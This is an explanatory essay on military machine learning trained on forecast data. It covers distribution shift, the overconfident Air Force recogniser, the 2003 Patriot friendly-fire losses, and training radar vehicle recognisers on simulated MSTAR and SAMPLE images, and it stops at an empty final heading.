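# Military machine learning trained on predicted battlefields, and how a system can tell that an input is outside its competence

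## Why models for war are trained on forecasts, and what can go wrong

Machine learning makes software from examples. Engineers collect inputs such as photographs or radar returns, label each with the right answer, and run a program that adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. The result is called a model. Armed forces use models to find vehicles in drone video, sort radar tracks and help staffs plan operations. Ideally, the examples would come from the war in which the model will be used. That war has usually not started, so militaries use predicted data, which are training examples based on expectations about a future war, such as simulated images or assumed enemy behaviour. Anyone who builds such a system or judges whether it is fit for use needs to know how much its performance drops when the forecast is wrong, and whether the system can detect that drop itself.

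The US Air Force tested an experimental recogniser, the part of a targeting system that finds and names objects. Major General Daniel Simpson, an assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, described the test in 2021, and *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account. The recogniser did well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then switched to another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the accuracy on this data was "maybe about 25 percent", but the software's confidence was 90 percent.

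These figures come from one general's spoken remarks. The article gives no score for the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so we cannot attribute the drop to the angle alone. The 90 percent could mean that the average confidence was 0.9 or that nine in ten answers carried high confidence. In the second case, at least 65 of every 100 answers were confident and wrong.

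Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, with good reason. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, a fraction *c* of the answers it gives with confidence *c* are correct. A model can be well calibrated and still inaccurate. A recogniser that is right a quarter of the time and attaches 25 percent confidence to its answers is useless for targeting, but a rule that sends any answer under 80 percent confidence to an analyst would keep it from doing much harm. Under the same rule, a large share of the Air Force recogniser's errors would get through without review.

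### What a test score covers

A modern recogniser is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. Each training step gives it an example, compares its answer with the correct one, computes a penalty called the loss, and shifts every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the doctoral thesis *War Machine Learning*, Vasankari (2026), a naval officer turned AI specialist, writes the step as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ stands for the adjustable values, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step. The answers improve over many thousands of repetitions. The procedure includes no definition of a missile. The values settle on whatever features separate the classes in the examples, and if every missile in the training set lies at a slant, features peculiar to the slanted view are enough to separate them.

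Engineers check whether the model has learned anything general by scoring it on examples held back from training. Let P(x,y) be the training distribution, the mix of inputs x and correct answers y from which the examples come, and let Q(x,y) be the mix that the model meets in use. If the n held-back examples are independent draws from P, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true error rate under P by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 10,000 images and an ε of two percentage points, that chance is less than one in a thousand. A test score can therefore be strong evidence about P, but it puts no limit on the error under Q. Testing a million more images from P would only sharpen the estimate of the error under P. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the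 belief that training, testing and use share one distribution the "closed-world assumption".

A model's makers can state its operating conditions, meaning the range of sensors, places, weather, targets and enemy behaviour for which they intend it. Its competence is the range of inputs on which its error stays below a stated limit, and the two ranges can differ. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the model may misread it because too few training images contain it. The model may also fail to learn another sign because the engineers tuned the training for the best overall score. An alarm for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training, may miss this last kind of failure, because the model can misread a sign that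 closely resembles its training images.

### Four ways a war can depart from its forecast

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. It helps to separate the kinds of shift because they have different remedies. The bar in P(y∣x) means "given", so the expression is the probability of answer y once the input x is known.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y∣x) = Q(y∣x) | A recogniser that learned tanks on summer grassland meets the same tanks in snow |
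| Changed proportions (label shift) | P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x∣y) = Q(x∣y) | An air defence system prepared for many missiles meets mostly friendly aircraft |
| Changed meaning (concept shift) | P(x) = Q(x), while P(y∣x) ≠ Q(y∣x) | A tank type that meant "enemy" in training now also belongs to an ally |
| New class | For some class y, P(y) = 0 but Q(y) > 0 | The enemy fields a drone that appears in no training image |

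Hodge and colleagues count new classes as a form of label shift. For military use, it is better to treat new classes separately from changes in class proportions. When only the proportions change, and engineers can estimate the new ones, they can correct the model's output without retraining it by multiplying each class's probability by Q(y)/P(y) and rescaling so that the total is one. For a class that was absent from training, P(y) is zero, so the correction is undefined. Worse, a recogniser with a fixed list of classes usually divides all its confidence among those classes, so it labels an unknown drone as one of them, sometimes with high confidence.

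Some shifts are also easier to detect than others. New weather or a new sensor leaves traces in the inputs. A change in proportions shows up only in counts over many inputs. A pure change of meaning leaves no trace in the inputs, since by definition Q(x) equals P(x). Software that examines only sensor data cannot detect that the tank in the picture has changed sides. That information has to come from outside, through intelligence or through someone checking results. Real wars mix all of these shifts, as the Air Force test probably did on a small scale. A new sensor and a new angle changed the inputs, and scenes with several missiles may have changed the proportions.

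### Why the real data are missing

The most obvious reason to train on forecasts is that wars are rare and differ from one another. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, by Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, contrasts this with commercial machine learning. Companies succeed with it where they can constrain the problem and collect plenty of representative cases, as a ride-sharing firm does with millions of trips. No army has data on a comparable number of invasions. The shortage is also uneven, and a military may have a lot of overhead imagery but almost none from the side. As the article on the Air Force test points out, a developer of self-driving cars who lacks pictures of pedestrians from some angle can take more, but nobody can do that with Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles.

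Vasankari notes that an adversary can also publish misleading doctrine or use different camouflage in peacetime to keep others from gathering accurate data. In an older electronic warfare technique, a jammer gradually raises the background noise, the radar's detection threshold rises with it, and attacking aircraft get closer before anyone sees them. Patients and hospitals generally want medical records to be right, whereas an adversary helps create the gaps in military data and benefits from them, which makes them more dangerous than random gaps would be.

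Armies also collect data that they cannot use to train models. According to Vasankari, secrecy rules and isolated networks keep data in separate stores. Units act on sensor data and then discard it. When they do keep it, they often lose what the operator understood at the time, or keep the analysis and delete the raw recording. Training needs both the raw input and a verified answer for each example, so analyses without recordings and images without verified answers are not enough.

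Some things remain hard to predict even with good archives. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, and argues that the second kind lacks both accurate models and direct observations. A forecast of how a missile flies therefore deserves more trust than a forecast of when its owner will fire it, and a single training set may well contain both.

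The substitutes for data from a future war have known weaknesses. Threat estimates list the equipment and habits that intelligence services attribute to an enemy, so they repeat any mistakes those services make. Exercises use real sensors in real weather, but friendly troops play the enemy. Simulations can produce any amount of data, including artificial radar images, but only of things their builders thought to include. Footage from the last war is real, but it shows another place and perhaps another enemy. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, lost accuracy when it moved to new theatres.

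### Patriot in 2003

The problem predates machine learning. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, used hand-written classification rules in 2003, and those rules also embodied a forecast. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, recounts asking a contractor's engineer where the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, a missile defence system of the early 1970s built to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and ambiguous. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode, but it came to rely on that mode after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

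The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which it rounded to a ratio of 4,000 friends to one enemy. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, but Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

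The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's identification equipment was faulty and did not reply to the battery's coded query. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

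Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the changed ratio does to an alarm. Let π be the share of enemy missiles among the objects in the sky, s the chance that the system marks a missile as a missile, and f the chance that it marks a friendly aircraft as one. Then:

P(missile ∣ alarm) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose for illustration that s is 1 and f is one in 10,000. In a heavy attack, with as many missiles as friendly aircraft, friendly aircraft set off about one alarm in 10,000. In Iraq, with s and f unchanged, nine missiles would set off nine alarms and 41,000 friendly flights would set off 4.1 on average, nearly a third of the total.

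In practice, two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 percent, were of friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army found this rate unacceptable. With two friendly aircraft engaged in 41,000 sorties, f was roughly one in 20,000. For friendly aircraft to make up only one percent of engagements at that ratio, f would have had to be about one in 450,000. An officer named Green, quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, defended the system by saying that 99.8 percent of more than 15,800 sorties by mid-April had escaped attack by their own side. Two losses in 15,800 would make the figure nearer 99.99 percent. Either figure gives the chance that a friendly flight goes unharmed, which matters to a pilot before take-off, but a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how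 likely the target is to be friendly.

The calculation simplifies what happened. Chance alone could produce two losses from a long-run average anywhere between about 0.2 and 7. The Board put the number of possible Patriot observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per observation was far lower than the rate per sortie. The second loss, a US Navy F/A-18, fits the formula badly. In Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference created a false missile track, a director ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending to fire, and a battery in automatic mode fired. The Board also blamed weak communications and an identification system that had already performed badly in many exercises. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as a case of flawed software acquisition. MIT Technology Review linked an excessive Patriot deployment to faulty intelligence, a finding absent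 from the Board's published summary. The changed ratio is best understood as a condition that made all the other weaknesses more dangerous.

The British inquiry called for much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq. These would probably have saved the Tornado, but they would also have made the battery's own safety depend on a narrower forecast. An Iraqi missile missing from the intelligence files might then have got through.

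### Is this a special problem for machines?

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, that large data sets may not exist for rare events such as a nuclear attack, or for an adversary's behaviour. Models trained on too little data, or used outside the narrow setting they were designed for, can do very well in the laboratory and then fail badly. Fear of falling behind a rival adds pressure to cut testing short. Horowitz and Scharre allow that militaries may be able to manage the risk with some changes to their existing procedures.

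Lindsay is more pessimistic, and expects opponents to deliberately push a conflict towards situations for which the other side's models have no training. He also repeats objections made by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that nobody can write fire-control software without assumptions about enemy weapons, that the enemy can change some of those weapons on the day of battle, and that no realistic test is possible beforehand. Lindsay's argument applies most strongly to command decisions. He accepts that ranges and exercises can supply training data for some tactical tasks, and a vehicle recogniser is much closer to those tasks than to command.

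The broadest claim comes from *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. It contends that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways no one can anticipate, so no one can warn users about those failures. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people. If the mistake never appeared in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting. In the press release for the study (UNIDIR, 2021), Holland Michel calls autonomous systems "unique" in having such wide-ranging, inevitable and unforeseeable failures.

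At least some of these failures were foreseeable. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks (Hawley, 2007), but the warning never reached operator training. The Air Force found its recogniser's weakness by changing the sensor and checking the results. Some failures will escape any test, but an organisation can also miss many that it could have found or had already found.

The reliance on forecasts may not be unique to machine learning. Armies have always planned and drilled against an assumed enemy, and if that makes a model unfit for war, it should make a soldier unfit too. The Patriot crews are good evidence for this view, because their training was wrong in much the same way as the computer's. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot's control officers had trained for 12 years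 mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms.

People can generally grasp context and a commander's intent, and set aside an order that no longer makes sense, which is why Horowitz and Scharre would treat them differently from models. But people are less able to do this when they have one minute to act, a missile symbol on the screen and a culture of trusting the machine. A better reason for treating models differently is that they are copied. A thousand copies of one model share every blind spot and will all fail at the same time, while soldiers with the same faulty training still differ in what they notice. Models also differ from soldiers in how they are repaired. Parnas observed that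 military software became reliable through changes made in the field, with programmers flown out to ships by helicopter, and that a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes leaves no time for such changes.

The counterclaim is partly right. Militaries routinely train on forecasts, so doing the same with a model is not in itself a flaw. But the Patriot crews lacked practice with situations that contradicted their expectations, and the Defense Science Board, in a passage that Hawley quotes, recommended training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A model's builders also have to include surprises in the predicted data deliberately.

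## Turning a forecast of the enemy into training data

Builders need to know what their predicted data already cover before they can add surprises. They therefore start by listing operating conditions, marking each as measured, predicted or unknown, and then generate examples to cover the list. Recognising vehicles in radar images illustrates these steps well, because public data sets let researchers train a model on simulated images alone and test it on real ones.

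### Radar images and the MSTAR measurements

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out a series of pulses from an antenna on a moving aircraft or satellite. A computer combines the echoes into one image, using the small frequency shifts that the motion causes. SAR works at night and through cloud, and metal objects stand out in the images, so it is useful to a military for finding vehicles.

The images look little like photographs. Flat plates and corners that face the radar appear as bright points, and much of the rest of a vehicle may barely show. The vehicle casts a radar shadow, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole scene. The depression angle measures how steeply the radar points down, and the azimuth determines which side of the vehicle faces it. Even a small change in either angle can change which points dominate the image, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target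 Recognition*, a review by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025).

Most research on radar images of military vehicles uses MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released this set of airborne radar images in the 1990s. Researchers usually use ten vehicle types from it: nine Soviet designs, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, and an American bulldozer.

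Researchers distinguish standard from extended operating conditions. Under standard conditions, a model trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees, which show the same individual vehicles in the same configuration and places. Extended conditions change something that would also change in a war. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, list other viewing angles, turned turrets, different equipment, partly hidden vehicles and differences between vehicles of one type. They also give the basic argument for simulation, which is that a recogniser that compares new images with stored measurements can handle only situations that someone has measured. Engineers can adjust a program that predicts a vehicle's appearance to any situation they can describe.

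The public data cover few extended conditions. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, show that only three of the ten vehicles have test images at 30 and 45 degrees. They also counted more than 17 versions of the standard test in the literature and more than 33 of the extended one, so scores reported in two papers under "extended operating conditions" may come from quite different tests.

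Networks now score about 99 percent under the standard conditions. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much of that score depends on the vehicle by blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The likely reason is that each vehicle stood on the same patch of ground in the training and test images.

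This shortcut does no visible harm until the scene changes. ATRNet-STAR, a newer Chinese collection, shows 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and it scored 96.8 percent on held-back images of those scenes but 22.8 percent on factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya hid the background in both training and testing, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors. A second network, pretrained on about 180,000 other radar images, relied on the background even more and scored 16.8 percent on the new scenes. Even real images can therefore make a poor training set if they come from too few places.

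### Measured, predicted or unknown

In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux sorted the inputs to a simulation in much the same way. They work at Scalian DS, a French company that develops radar simulators for the defence ministry. They knew the radar, so they simulated it accurately. They knew the vehicles only in part, so they approximated them. They treated the surroundings as unknown and varied them at random. The table below extends their scheme to the conditions the builder of a vehicle recogniser would have to list.

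| Condition | Mark | What the builder does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution and noise of the builder's own radar | Measured | Copies them in the simulation |
| Depression angle and azimuth | Depression angle measured for every image; azimuth depends on how the vehicle is parked | Covers the expected range in small steps |
| Shape of each enemy vehicle | Predicted | Makes 3D models from photographs and drawings |
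| Turret position, fuel drums, added armour | Predicted in part | Simulates several versions |
| Terrain of the likely battlefield | Measured if aircraft can image it in peacetime, otherwise unknown | Uses real backgrounds or varies simulated ones |
| Roughness and moisture of the ground under the vehicle | Unknown | Varies them at random |
| Vehicle types missing from the intelligence files | Unknown | Cannot simulate them and needs another safeguard |

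Each mark should describe what the builder knows about the coming war. MSTAR contains thousands of measured backgrounds, but they seem to come from a single field, and the background of any other battlefield is still unknown.

Some unknowns can be measured before a war starts. Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, pasted simulated vehicles into real radar images of fields and built-up areas and trained two networks to find them. They then tested the networks on real vehicles pasted into backgrounds the networks had not seen. The better network reached an average precision of 91 percent, a score that combines how many vehicles it found with how many of its finds were right. This counted a find as right even if the box the network drew fit the true one only loosely. When a closer fit was required,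 the score was 83 percent. Because the networks might have learned to spot the seams left by pasting, the team also tested them on whole MSTAR images joined together, with the vehicles still on their original ground. The same network scored 85 percent on that test with the loose fit. An air force with peacetime radar images of a likely battlefield could use them as backgrounds in the same way.

### How fast the list grows

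In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles at three depression angles and 720 azimuths, one every half degree, which produced 21,600 images. They then repeated each image with 30 ground surfaces of varying roughness and moisture, which raised the total to 648,000.

This list is still narrow, with only three depression angles (16, 17 and 18 degrees) and one turret position and one set of equipment for each vehicle. Suppose a builder wanted every whole degree of depression from 15 to 60, 36 turret positions, and each vehicle with and without external fuel drums. If every vehicle had a turret, the total would be 10 × 46 × 720 × 30 × 36 × 2, or about 715 million images. The French team's simulator produces roughly 50 images a second on one graphics card, so the job would take more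 than five months. A few dozen cards would finish it in days, and a model can also train on a random sample of the combinations, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than knowing what to put on the list.

Shaya's experiments indicate roughly how fine the steps in depression angle must be. Using real images of the 40 civilian vehicles, Shaya trained networks on different combinations of four angles, always with 230 images per vehicle, and tested them on the angles left out. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent at that angle. With the total number of images fixed, adding angles did not help because each angle then had fewer images. Smaller gaps may reduce accuracy much less, but the data set has no steps finer than 15 degrees.

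Missing training angles reduce accuracy more when only some vehicle types lack them. Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees and ten types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised the ten incomplete types 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent accuracy when all 40 types lacked training images at that angle. In the mixed case, the networks mislabelled 89.5 percent of the images of incomplete types as complete types. Shaya's explanation is that they had learned to associate steep views with the complete types. Many armies probably have a similar collection, with images of their own vehicles from every angle and of the enemy's from only a few, so their recognisers could label enemy vehicles as friendly. Shaya suggests measuring the difference between each new image's angle and the nearest training angle for each candidate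 type, and passing the image to an analyst when the difference is large.

The 648,000 images leave out turning turrets, removable fuel tanks, other surface materials and nearby trees, which Camus and colleagues name as future work. Field modifications are harder to cover, because crews may weld on extra armour or cages after the war begins, and an engineer can only guess at their shape beforehand. The list also leaves out deliberate disguise. A vehicle type that intelligence has missed gets no training images, so the builder has to rely on a separate detector to catch it.

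### From a 3D model to a radar image

Once an entry is on the list, the builder has to turn it into images. With the French simulators, the process runs as follows:

1. An engineer takes a 3D model of the vehicle, whose surface consists of many small flat facets, and gives each facet a material with known reflective properties.
2. The engineer places the vehicle on simulated ground and sets the radar's depression angle and azimuth.
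3. The simulator works out the paths along which radar waves can travel to the vehicle and back, including those that bounce between the vehicle and the ground, and calculates the echo from each path.
4. It adds up the echoes on a grid. This produces an ideal image with no noise, in which every reflector is a sharp point.
5. It blurs the ideal image to match the real radar's resolution, then adds noise and a background. The correct label comes free, because the engineer chose the vehicle.

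The 3D model does not have to come from the manufacturer. Kim, Jang and colleagues note in *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) that engineers can reconstruct a foreign vehicle from drawings, photographs and video. The French team downloaded its models from the internet and, in 2022, compared them with photographs and manuals. The bulldozer was 30 centimetres too long, and its blade was raised, while the real one rested on the ground. The truck lacked its front winch and rear bumper. The anti-aircraft gun's turret pointed the wrong way, and the log on its back was given the radar properties of metal. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux kept these errors, reasoning that a military modelling an enemy's vehicles would make similar ones.

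The simulators also simplify the physics. A real SAR image combines hundreds or thousands of pulses sent from different points along the flight path. The French simulators calculate only the view from the middle of the path, which saves a lot of time but misses effects such as shadows that shift during the flight. Salsa, the newer simulator, follows rays as they bounce off the vehicle. With one ray per square centimetre, it made 21,600 images in about seven minutes, and recognisers trained on them scored 85 percent on real MSTAR images. Using a hundred times as many rays took about seven hours and did not improve accuracy. With only one ray per tenth of a square metre, a patch about 30 centimetres across, accuracy fell to 42 percent.

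The ground mattered more than the extra rays. Camus and colleagues made several versions of the training set that differed only in how the vehicle and the ground reflected waves to each other:

| Ground in the training images | Accuracy on real MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Flat ground | 79.4% |
| One rough surface (nine tried) | 82.3% to 86.4% |
| All nine rough surfaces, drawn at random | 86.5% |

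A wrong guess about roughness could therefore lower the score by more than four points, and leaving out the bounces lowered it by 8.5. Moisture made little difference. The last row is the most useful to a builder because it matches the best single surface without anyone having to know in advance which surface that was.

The MSTAR vehicles apparently stood on one field, so the team used simulated images to test how well these recognisers work when the ground changes. Recognisers trained on one surface lost 3.7 points on average when the surface changed, while those trained on all nine scored between 92 and 95 percent on every surface. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, so these scores are weak evidence of accuracy in real use, but the difference between the two kinds of training is more credible.

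### Narrowing the gap between simulated and real images

A recogniser that learns from raw simulated images does badly on real ones. In the 2022 experiments, an ordinary network scored between 19 and 24 percent on the MSTAR test, depending on how bright the team made the simulated ground. The network had learned its simulated images well, so a builder who looked only at the training results would have had no warning. One simple cause was that every simulated vehicle sat in the exact centre of its image. Shifting the vehicles by up to five pixels raised the best of these scores from 23.5 to 43.1 percent.

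The main remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated conditions at random in the hope that the real ones fall inside the range. Let c stand for conditions such as noise and background brightness, and let r(c) be the distribution from which the builder draws them. The training distribution then becomes a mixture:

P(x,y) = ∫ P(x,y ∣ c) r(c) dc

Randomisation replaces an exact forecast with a range, which can still be wrong. If r(c) covers the conditions of the war, the model has trained on something like them. It is also less likely to rely on the background, because a feature that varies at random no longer helps to tell one vehicle from another. The model has neither protection if the real conditions lie outside r(c).

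Camus and colleagues randomly chose a new radar resolution, noise level, vehicle position and background for every image on each pass through the training set. Background brightness varied over 15 decibels, roughly a factor of 30. The software also erased half of the vehicle's brightest points at random. The team compared this method with training on fixed backgrounds. A fixed background close to the true MSTAR brightness scored 43.1 percent, while one that was 5 decibels darker, or about a third as bright, scored 25.5 percent. A modest error in a single forecast therefore lowered the score by more than 17 points. Randomisation scored 50.5 percent and required no guess about the exact brightness.

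Adversarial training raised this to 66.7 percent. Before each ordinary training step, this method shifts the pixels of the image x in the direction that raises the loss L:

x′ = x + ε ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖

Here ∇ₓL is the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε sets the size of the change. The network trains on the worsened image x′ with the original label. Because the change targets whatever the network currently relies on, the network has to learn features that still work after the change.

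A larger network brought the score to 73.4 percent. Averaging the answers of ten networks, and then averaging over shifted copies of each test image, brought it to 75.3 percent. The recogniser was right on 96 percent of images of the 2S1 howitzer but only 48 percent of those of the BRDM-2 scout car, so the overall score greatly overstates how well it would have worked for a unit looking for scout cars.

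Another approach uses real images to make simulated ones more realistic. This can be done with a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters the simulated images while another tries to tell them from real ones. Camus and colleagues report that this method has reached almost 95 percent, including in their own earlier work, but could not improve images of vehicle types it had never seen. It therefore fails for a new enemy vehicle, where a builder would need it most. An earlier attempt by Cha and colleagues, with a different kind of refining network, reached only 55 percent.

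A small number of real images can still help. *Matching Component Analysis for Transfer Learning* (2019) used 100 pairs of real and simulated images, each pair showing the same vehicle, to find a representation in which the two kinds of image look alike. A simple classifier trained on simulated images in this representation scored 87 percent on real ones, compared with 62 percent for a baseline. Newer image generators, such as diffusion models, offer more ways to produce training images, though *A Task-Driven and Quality-Assured Agent Framework for SAR Data Generation* (2026) notes that every method has its own drawbacks, risks and assumptions.

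Builders can also combine simulators, on the theory that each makes different mistakes. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two simulators. MOCEM, the older French simulator, searches the 3D model for shapes that reflect strongly, such as plates and corners, and calculates their echoes from formulas. Salsa traces rays without first picking out particular shapes. With the same 3D models, materials and training method, training on MOCEM's images gave 80.6 percent accuracy on the MSTAR test, and training on Salsa's gave 86.4 percent. Training on both sets gave 87.9 percent, a small gain over Salsa alone, but the choice of simulator can by itself change accuracy by almost six points.

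### How far to trust the scores

The highest scores for training on simulated images alone come from SAMPLE, a set of about 1,350 pairs of real and simulated radar images that AFRL released in 2019. Its makers modelled the specific vehicles that the radar had imaged, using notes and photographs from the measurements to match each vehicle's equipment. They also shifted the real images so that each vehicle was in exactly the same position as in the paired simulated image. Nobody could align images this way in a war, because finding the right simulated image requires knowing what the vehicle is.

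In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues trained several networks on SAMPLE's simulated images, using techniques such as added noise and adversarial training. Together, the networks recognised almost 95 percent of the real images. Kim and colleagues later reached 95 percent with a single standard network, which had scored 52 percent without their method. The method fits three bell curves to the brightness values of each simulated image, two mainly for ground and shadow and one mainly for the vehicle. It then changes the average of the two darker curves by up to 60 percent and their spread by up to 40 percent, adds noise, and leaves the vehicle's curve unchanged. Across eight types of network, accuracy with this method ranged from 88 to 95 percent.

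Camus and colleagues made SAMPLE slightly less idealized by undoing the alignment and adding real images of other T-72s and of other BMP-2s, an infantry fighting vehicle. The best of Inkawhich's methods then scored 49 percent, or 66 percent with randomly shifted training images. Later papers by Camus's team compare this 66 percent with the original 95, which overstates the drop because the 95 came from several networks combined and the 66 from single networks. In single networks, the same technique fell from 89.5 to 66.1 percent, a loss of 23 points, even though most of the 3D models still matched the real vehicles.

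Other approaches have landed in between. Ødegaard and colleagues reached 65 percent in a study of ships, using an ordinary network and simulated images. Delhommé and colleagues reached almost 71 percent on MSTAR by altering the simulated bright points in physically plausible ways. The main results are easier to compare with their designs beside them:

| Work | Simulated training images | Real test images | Accuracy |
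|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021 | SAMPLE, copied from the measured vehicles | SAMPLE, aligned with the simulations | Almost 95% |
| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | SAMPLE, with randomised ground and noise | SAMPLE, at a slightly different depression angle | 95% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2022, retesting Inkawhich's methods | SAMPLE | SAMPLE, unaligned and with extra vehicle variants | 66% |
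| Delhommé and colleagues, 2025 | MOCEM, with altered bright points | MSTAR | Almost 71% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2022 | MOCEM, off-the-shelf 3D models | MSTAR, with vehicle variants | 75% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa, off-the-shelf 3D models | MSTAR, with vehicle variants | 88% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2026 | Salsa, off-the-shelf 3D models on nine surfaces | MSTAR, with vehicle variants | 87% |

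The French results are the most useful to a builder, because their 3D models contained the kinds of error that an intelligence estimate would contain. Training on raw simulation gave at best 23.5 percent accuracy, and training on real images gives about 99 percent. The 2025 result of 87.9 percent closes roughly 85 percent of that gap. Some of the remaining errors are mild. The recogniser mistook a fifth of the T-72 images for the similar T-62, and counting the two tanks as one class raises its accuracy to 92 percent. That is good enough for counting tanks, but the confusion would matter if one side used only T-62s and the other only T-72s.

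The 99 percent figure is a generous upper bound, because it comes from tests on the same vehicles in the same places as the training images. In 2022 the French team trained an older type of network on real images that included only one of MSTAR's three T-72s. It recognised that tank 93 percent of the time and the other two 72 percent. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80 to 68 percent. The team's simulation-trained recogniser scored 77 percent on the T-72s and 80 percent on the BMP-2s. The comparison covers only two vehicle types, and the methods differed as well as the data, but it suggests that real images of one particular tank are not necessarily better for training than decent simulations of the type.

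A roughly correct forecast of the target can therefore close much of the gap. In these experiments, "roughly correct" meant dimensions wrong by some tens of centimetres, a turret facing the wrong way or a missing fuel drum. None of the recognisers was tested on a forecast that named the wrong vehicles. Every test image showed one of ten known types, so "none of these" was never the correct answer. The measurements are also about 30 years old, and no opponent was trying to defeat the recognisers.

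Long use has weakened the test set too. A bibliography from AFRL (2004) already listed more than two dozen publications on the public MSTAR images, and researchers have kept using them since. As they keep the methods that score well, they gradually fit their choices to those images. Hoeffding's inequality gives a less than one percent chance that measured accuracy is off by more than three points when one model, fixed in advance, is tested on 3,203 independent images. For 100 such models, it guarantees only that the chance of at least one such error is below 63 percent, and the model with the best score is a likely candidate. Shaya also notes that views of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, so the MSTAR images don't meet the independence assumption.

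The best answer to this objection is a blind trial that Camus and colleagues reported in 2025. The people who made the simulations and trained the recognisers never saw the test images, which showed different vehicles and came from a different radar. The team calls the results similar but gives no scores. It also concludes that real images of a target seem more useful for adjusting the simulation and checking the finished recogniser than for training. On that advice, a military with only a handful of radar images of a new enemy vehicle would keep at least some of them out of the training set.

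## Testing before the real conditions are available

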